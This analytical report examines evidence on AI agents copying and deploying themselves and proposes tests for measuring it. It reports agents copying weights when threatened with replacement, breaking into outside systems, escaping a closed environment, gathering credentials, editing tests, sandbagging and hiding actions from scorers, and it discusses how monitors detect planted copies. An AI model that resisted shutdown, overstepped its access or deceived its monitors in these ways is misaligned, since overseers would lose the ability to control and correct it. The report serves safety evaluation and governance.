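Real incidents can't show how often agents copy themselves when they have both a reason and an opportunity, because nobody knows how many agents were in that position. Zhang, Yu and colleagues created such situations on purpose in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). They put agents in charge of services on a server cluster, where the agents could start more copies of themselves, but didn't tell them to replicate. In one scenario, the workload changed and the agent had to keep the service responsive. In another, the agent was threatened with termination.

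The researchers measured how often the agents made more copies than needed and how many extra copies they made. More than half of the 21 models had an overall risk score above the researchers' safety threshold of 0.5. The score combines different measurements, so 0.5 doesn't mean that an agent made too many copies in half of its runs.

An obvious objection is that administrators start more copies of a busy service all the time. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing clusters, can do this automatically. If four copies are each running at 90% of capacity and the target is 60%, it calculates

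4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6

and starts two more. An agent that starts ten more has wasted computing power, but it hasn't done anything unauthorised if its job includes choosing the number.

Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this objection by counting only the copies beyond what the work required. But an agent might start too many copies because it misjudges demand or expects another surge. The high scores are therefore good evidence that agents will copy themselves without being told to, but much weaker evidence that they will do so without permission.

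Copying under threat of termination, which Pan and colleagues also saw, is harder to explain as normal administration. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) reports similar tests by Apollo Research. When o1 found memos saying that a new model would replace it, it tried in 2% of cases to copy what it took to be its own weights over the new model. These scenarios gave the models an unusually clear reason to copy themselves and an easy way to do it, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

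The harness, the instructions and the choice of model also make a large difference to how agents behave. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its models compromise systems outside their task. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the models had the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

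OpenAI's result is reassuring about agents in ordinary products, but less so about what would happen after a successful self-deployment. Even if agents rarely copy themselves, a new copy might run on a different harness without those instructions, and could then be much more willing to copy itself again.

### A drive to persist or too much effort on a task

Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the Hugging Face attack was a major step towards agents that deploy themselves and hold on to power. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers.

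She argues that agents had become more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive, and were acting together on a much larger scale. Another jump of the same size could give them a reason to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. She expects leading agents to be capable of maintaining one within six months, by the end of February 2027. The deployment could then bring in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As staff handed over more of their work, the agents could eventually control the company and the development of later models.

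Her forecast goes further than METR's Frontier Risk Report, which found in the spring that agents couldn't yet make rogue deployments robust. The "50%" is an impression rather than a measurement, and it isn't her estimate of the chance of a takeover.

Others think the agents tried much too hard to complete a task. OpenAI attributes the attack to cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals, but it still calls the incident a "warning shot". A commenter on Cotra's post wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since communicating and hiding information can simply be useful ways to finish a task. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, attributes the intense public response to commentators already primed by stories of superintelligent AI escaping human control.

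A milder incident at OpenAI fits this explanation well. The company had told a model working on a public benchmark to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its closed environment and then submitted the results on GitHub. It did so only to follow the benchmark's instructions, and it gained nothing that would help it survive.

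The evidence from July mostly supports this view. Agents gave reasons related to the scorer, and some were willing to end their own runs. None is known to have started a model elsewhere, even though they had broken into a site that hosts open-weight models for download. Their not doing so is only moderate evidence, because the servers they controlled may have lacked suitable processors and a weaker model would have helped them little.

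OpenAI found that some of the agents had stopped considering what would help them finish their own tasks and had begun gathering access and login details for the group. They also passed their work on to agents that would still be running after they stopped. A project can continue this way even if none of the agents working on it tries to survive.

Cotra's account of July is closer to the task-based explanation than her conclusion suggests. She writes that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term, and that their efforts to disguise their actions were aimed at the scorer. The disagreement is mainly about what more capable agents will do next. Her forecast that they will soon be able to maintain a hidden deployment is plausible, given how quickly their technical skills are improving. There is less evidence that they will want one, although a hard task might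 be enough to make them want it, as in Wiblin's account.

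## Evidence that would settle the question

Nobody tried to remove the copies made in the 2026 experiments, and investigators reported no copies in that year's incidents. Better evidence can be obtained. Before asking for it, an assessor should decide how much each possible result would change their judgement, because almost any result can look decisive afterwards to someone who already holds a view.

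### How much a result should count

A result supports the claim to the extent that one would expect it if the claim were true and not otherwise. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false).

If an assessor reported that an agent had kept a model running for a month on a server somebody had given it, that would be only weak evidence for the claim. The chance of that result is perhaps 90% if the claim is true, but it might still be 70% if the claim is false, since agents could be good at upkeep and yet be unable to get a server themselves. With those numbers, a reader who had thought the claim 30% likely should now think it about 36% likely.

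Suppose instead that an agent with an ordinary employee's access left a copy of itself on the company's cloud account, and staff had not found it a week later. If the chance of this result is 80% when agents can deploy themselves and 10% when they can't, a reader who put the probability that they can at 30% should raise it to 77%. These percentages are guesses, but most of the doubt about self-deployment is now about whether agents can get money and machines and avoid being removed, so another demonstration of engineering skill should change few minds.

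### Designing a decisive test

The test should run on a closed network, with permission from everyone whose machines or staff take part. If the agent succeeded on the open internet, the test would cause the accident that the assessor is worried about. Anthropic's testers wrongly thought that Claude was offline in all four of its break-ins, so someone outside the test team should check the connections before each run. A closed network is less realistic because it has no real banks or strangers. To make the test more realistic, the assessor could ask a cloud company and a payment firm to put the agent's applications through their normal checks, without telling the fraud staff which applicants are part of the test.

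The agent should start with no money. If it had a few thousand dollars, it could cover its costs for the whole month, and the test would show only that it can spend money. To earn money it needs customers, so the assessor has to hire people to buy its work at market prices and complain when the work is bad. Simulated customers would be cheaper, but they might pay too readily.

Many working agents already have access to an employer's cloud account, so a test in which the agent starts with nothing is stricter than the claim requires. The assessor should also run a version in which the agent has a job, an employee's login and a normal spending limit, because an agent that fails every time without money might still succeed with a job. The version without money is better for testing whether a population of copies could support itself, while the version with a job is better for testing whether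 one copy could last a week.

Defenders should protect the network as an ordinary company would and read alerts alongside their other work. If they know an agent is loose and have nothing else to do, they will find it sooner than a real team would. On day 21, the assessor tells them about the copies and gives them three days to remove every one, with the cloud company's help. The assessor then uses the last days of the test to check whether any copies survived and whether their number recovers.

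Some of the machines should be of kinds that nobody has prepared the agent for, and many should be too weak to run its model, as on a real network. An agent might then fail because no suitable machine was within reach. To guard against this, the assessor can ask a skilled person to attempt the same task first.

A four-week test is long enough for passwords to expire, bills to arrive and a software update to break something. On day three, the assessor should end the agent's original session. Anything that still works afterwards is running by itself. The control program that OpenAI's agents installed at Hugging Face would have failed this check, because its instructions came from agents at OpenAI.

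Nobody should help the agent, even by restarting a frozen program. But without help, a trivial mistake can end a run on the first day, and the assessor then learns nothing about the later steps. Extra runs can start from a later stage to test those steps, as long as the assessor reports them separately.

### Counting copies and runs

The assessor should count the working copies each day by checking the machines directly. A copy should count as working only if it can answer a new question and complete a small repair, since a model that can only reply to greetings can't maintain itself.

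The number of copies running each day is a better measure than the total number made. Suppose one run produces 12 copies in two days and defenders remove them all by day five, while another never has more than two copies but still has two on day 28. The second run is the more successful self-deployment. Researchers can also use the daily count to estimate the reproduction number. If ten copies together make eight new ones before defenders remove them, the number is 0.8 and the population is shrinking.

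Thirty 28-day runs would cost roughly $3 million, not counting payments to customers or the cost of building the network. In each run, twenty H100 processors at $2.50 an hour each would cost $33,600, and one defender on duty around the clock at $100 an hour would cost $67,200. The total is too much for most university groups but small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

Thirty runs are too few to rule out a low success rate. If all of them fail, the true rate could still be almost 10%, and an agent with a 1% success rate would fail all 30 about 74% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 runs with no successes, which would cost $30 million. Even a 1% rate could be a realistic risk if many agents make the attempt.

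Recording where each run ended makes a small sample more useful. If 28 of 30 runs stop at an identity check, the assessor has found the barrier and can ask how long it will last. If the runs stop at 15 different places, slightly more reliable agents might complete the whole task.

### When a failed test means little

An agent may fail a test because the testers equipped it badly. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because harnesses keep improving. The Palisade results should also be read as a lower bound, since Air and colleagues did not tune their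 harness for any particular open-weight model or train any model to replicate.

An assessor can check whether a test has measured the limit of an agent's ability by giving the agent a better harness, notes from earlier attempts or extra training. If any of these still raises the success rate, the test has not yet measured that limit.

OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses. That is the right choice for measuring skill, but customers use a different version, so the results show little about whether that one would try to copy itself without permission. To find out, the assessor needs a separate test that gives the customer version an unrelated task and doesn't mention copying.

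Results from such tests depend heavily on the situation, so no single number can describe an agent's propensity. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, although success rates on its replication tasks rose sharply. They also cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

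A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which AI researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to find a test method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Evaluators can check for sandbagging by giving the agent the same installation task in two settings, once presented as routine office work and once as part of the replication test. If it succeeds 95% of the time in the first setting and 40% in the second, a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference.

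Recognising a test can also make an agent bolder. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after testers told it that it was in a simulation. A low rate of attempts in an obvious test may therefore understate or overstate the rate in real use.

### What to look for

The table lists results that would bear on the claim, including some from ordinary business records.

| Observation | Condition it bears on | Direction |
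|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps a model running for a month without help | Upkeep | Slightly towards the claim |
| An agent earns more than its computing costs for a month, with no human business behind it | Machines and money | Strongly towards a lasting population, slightly towards a single copy |
| An agent passes identity checks at several ordinary providers | Machines and money | Towards the claim |
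| A copy made with an employee's access lasts a week while staff read their alerts | Machines, installation, upkeep and survival | Strongly towards the claim |
| Copies survive a coordinated takedown and their number recovers | Survival against removal | Strongly towards a lasting population |
| Well-equipped agents repeatedly fail at the same step | Whichever condition that step belongs to | Away from the claim, while the step stays hard |
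| Staff repeatedly find planted copies within hours | Survival against removal | Away from the claim at that company |
| A search of millions of ordinary runs finds no attempts | An attempt takes place | Slightly away from the claim |
| Investigators confirm an unprompted copy that ran for a week on a machine without permission | All six | Shows that it can happen, but not how often |

An agent's income is easy to overstate. An agent might take in $6,000 in a month and spend $3,600 renting two H100s, which looks like a profit of $2,400. If customers then get $2,700 back, it has lost $300. The assessor should wait until refunds and disputed card payments are settled before calling the agent self-supporting.

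Whether passing an identity check counts as evidence depends on how the agent did it. Persuading someone to lend it a passport would not count, because the claim rules out human accomplices. Deceiving the checking software would count, and so would finding a provider that hardly checks, though success there would reflect the provider's laxity more than the agent's ability.

The cheapest informative test is probably for a company to have a trusted employee start an unapproved copy of a model somewhere on its systems, then measure how long other staff take to find it. This requires no dangerous agent. If the chance of discovery is the same every day and the median time to discovery is *m* days, the copy lasts a week undetected with probability 2^(−7/*m*). That is 62% for a median of ten days, 9% for two days and under 1% for one day. These figures would be too high for a clumsy agent and might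 be too low for a careful one.

Such a drill would be a good way to test OpenAI's new monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and use about 20% more computing. Planting a copy would test whether the alert comes on time and whether anybody acts on it. It would not provide evidence about copies of open-weight models on other companies' servers.

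### What should change people's minds

Sceptics have mostly objected that researchers chose easy targets, told the agents to spread and had nobody defending the network. These objections would be answered if, in several runs out of 30, a copy outlasted its original session by a week on a network with working staff, but not by higher success rates on the same targets. Sceptics who accept that test as fair should not then ask for a self-supporting population or a real disaster, since the claim requires neither.

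A worried reader should accept a negative result if the agents were well equipped, did not refuse, and failed both with and without an employer's account. The result would be more convincing if a better harness made no difference and the next generation of models failed at the same step. It would also help if staff quickly found planted copies, because that test doesn't depend on getting the best performance out of an agent.

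If agents fail to deploy themselves because their engineering is unreliable, that result may stop being reassuring within months at the recent pace of improvement. A failure caused by an identity check could stay reassuring for longer, as long as the provider keeps checking. So for anyone worried about self-deployment, why agents failed matters more than how often they failed.

### The small-model forecast

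Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on their replication tests by the end of December 2026. Running such a model on the same eight emulated devices would test the forecast directly.

The result would depend heavily on retries. At the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B had in the Palisade test, an agent with one attempt at each device would complete all eight about once in 6,600 runs. With six independent attempts at each, it would complete all eight about 48% of the time. A report that a small model has matched GLM-5.2 should therefore state how many attempts the model had.

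It should also include more than five runs. GLM-5.2 reached every device in four of five runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be from about 38% to 96%. A small model with a 50% success rate would have about a 19% chance of doing at least as well in five runs. Twenty or more runs of each model would make a fair comparison.

A confirmed success would show that a much smaller model can do the installations, though still only on unlocked devices. If small models succeed three months after the deadline, the forecast will have been wrong, but that would be little reassurance because the claim runs to the end of 2028.

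### How Anthropic moved the bar

AI companies have their own rules about which test results should lead to stronger protections. Anthropic made autonomous replication one of the triggers for a set of safeguards called ASL-3 in the first version of its policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it reached a new capability level without adequate protections.

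In October 2024, Anthropic turned the trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, the company would run further tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require them. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had chosen replication to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not warrant ASL-3 protections.

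Air and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped replication from those thresholds entirely in version 3.0, in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that automates research, and one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The last covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. An agent working inside an AI company could meet that threshold, though a modest agent on a rented server probably would not.

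Version 3.0 also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will determine the pace of development. So even if replication had stayed on the list, reaching that threshold would no longer have the automatic effect it would have had in 2023.

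Anthropic's reason for the 2024 change is sound for the low level of replication that the company first considered, because copying itself onto an unguarded server does not make a model catastrophic. It is a weaker reason for having no threshold at a higher level, such as when copies keep growing in number while defenders try to remove them.

### How OpenAI moved the bar

In April 2025, OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category, which had included replication. Self-improvement became a tracked category, which means OpenAI measures it before major releases and requires safeguards above certain levels. Autonomous replication became a research category, and Air and colleagues point out that it no longer delays a release.

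For OpenAI to make a risk a tracked category, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One unauthorised copy running for a week falls far short of that threshold.

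OpenAI's definition of replication is also narrow. It covers agents that survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown, gather resources and cause severe harm through crime, all without using abilities from the tracked categories. An agent that spread by advanced hacking would therefore fall under the cybersecurity category.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas, and warned readers that its list of changes was incomplete. The objection is fair about replication. If an agent's ability to replicate becomes dangerous, OpenAI's listed response is to make replication a tracked category, but the company has not said which safeguards would then apply.

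The cybersecurity category fills part of the gap. OpenAI recognises that a model able to hack and to work alone for long periods could get past the company's own containment and monitoring, which would undermine its control of every other risk. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company released it with stronger protections. However, a model may not need to hack anything to run a copy of itself on a borrowed cloud account.

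A threshold also helps only if the company applies it to the right model. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was running without the new monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy appears to be the current one. The company covers misaligned agents in its Risk Reports, which describe what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how staff monitor them. Anthropic has committed to a full outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Its oversight trust can request a review at other times.

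OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It does not appear to have published a replacement, and it still used the old framework to classify Astra in September. Since May, OpenAI has also used its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That framework has three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

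Only the top tier mentions an agent that can gather resources and expand against active countermeasures, and that tier also describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. An agent could run an unauthorised copy of itself for a week, or perhaps maintain a small population of copies, long before it reached that standard.

### Replication as a proxy

In the 2024 forum debate about rogue agents, researchers also disagreed about the purpose of a replication threshold. One did not find replicating agents very alarming in themselves, but thought that ruling out replication was a natural way to rule out most direct danger. If a model can't rent a server and keep itself running, it is unlikely to manage something much harder. On this view, replication is a concrete proxy for general autonomy, which is hard to measure. The Fudan results fit this view, since success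 at copying rose with general test scores about as closely as with coding scores.

Another participant agreed that the proxy worked, but only because the bar was so low. Most people could do the tasks involved in buying computing power, whereas the more plausible disasters require hacking skills at or above expert level. A low bar is useful while models fail to clear it, but once they do, evaluators can't use it to tell a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

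The researcher who favoured the threshold replied that replication would matter more in combination with self-improvement. If an agent could survive by itself, even moderate skill at improving itself or training a successor would be frightening, and testers would struggle to rule out every way it could do either. The critic answered that rogue agents would have far less computing power than the leading companies and could keep up only if those companies slowed down. The first researcher was worried about that case, and guessed that powerful agents at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

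Replication is also a poor measure of the danger an agent poses inside an AI company. An agent too careless to survive outside the company could still do serious damage with the access it has inside, and the participants accepted that an agent failing a replication test would not rule this out. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because the agents did their damage without any known copy of a model outside OpenAI.

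Replication is no longer useful as a general warning sign, because current agents pass the easy versions of the test and companies can measure hacking, sabotage and automated research more directly. It still deserves its own threshold because a developer cannot withdraw a model once its copies replace themselves faster than people can remove them. That is close to OpenAI's criterion of harm that nobody can remedy. A sensible threshold would be a reproduction number above one against active defenders, and a company could set it without waiting for a model that outperforms the best human experts.
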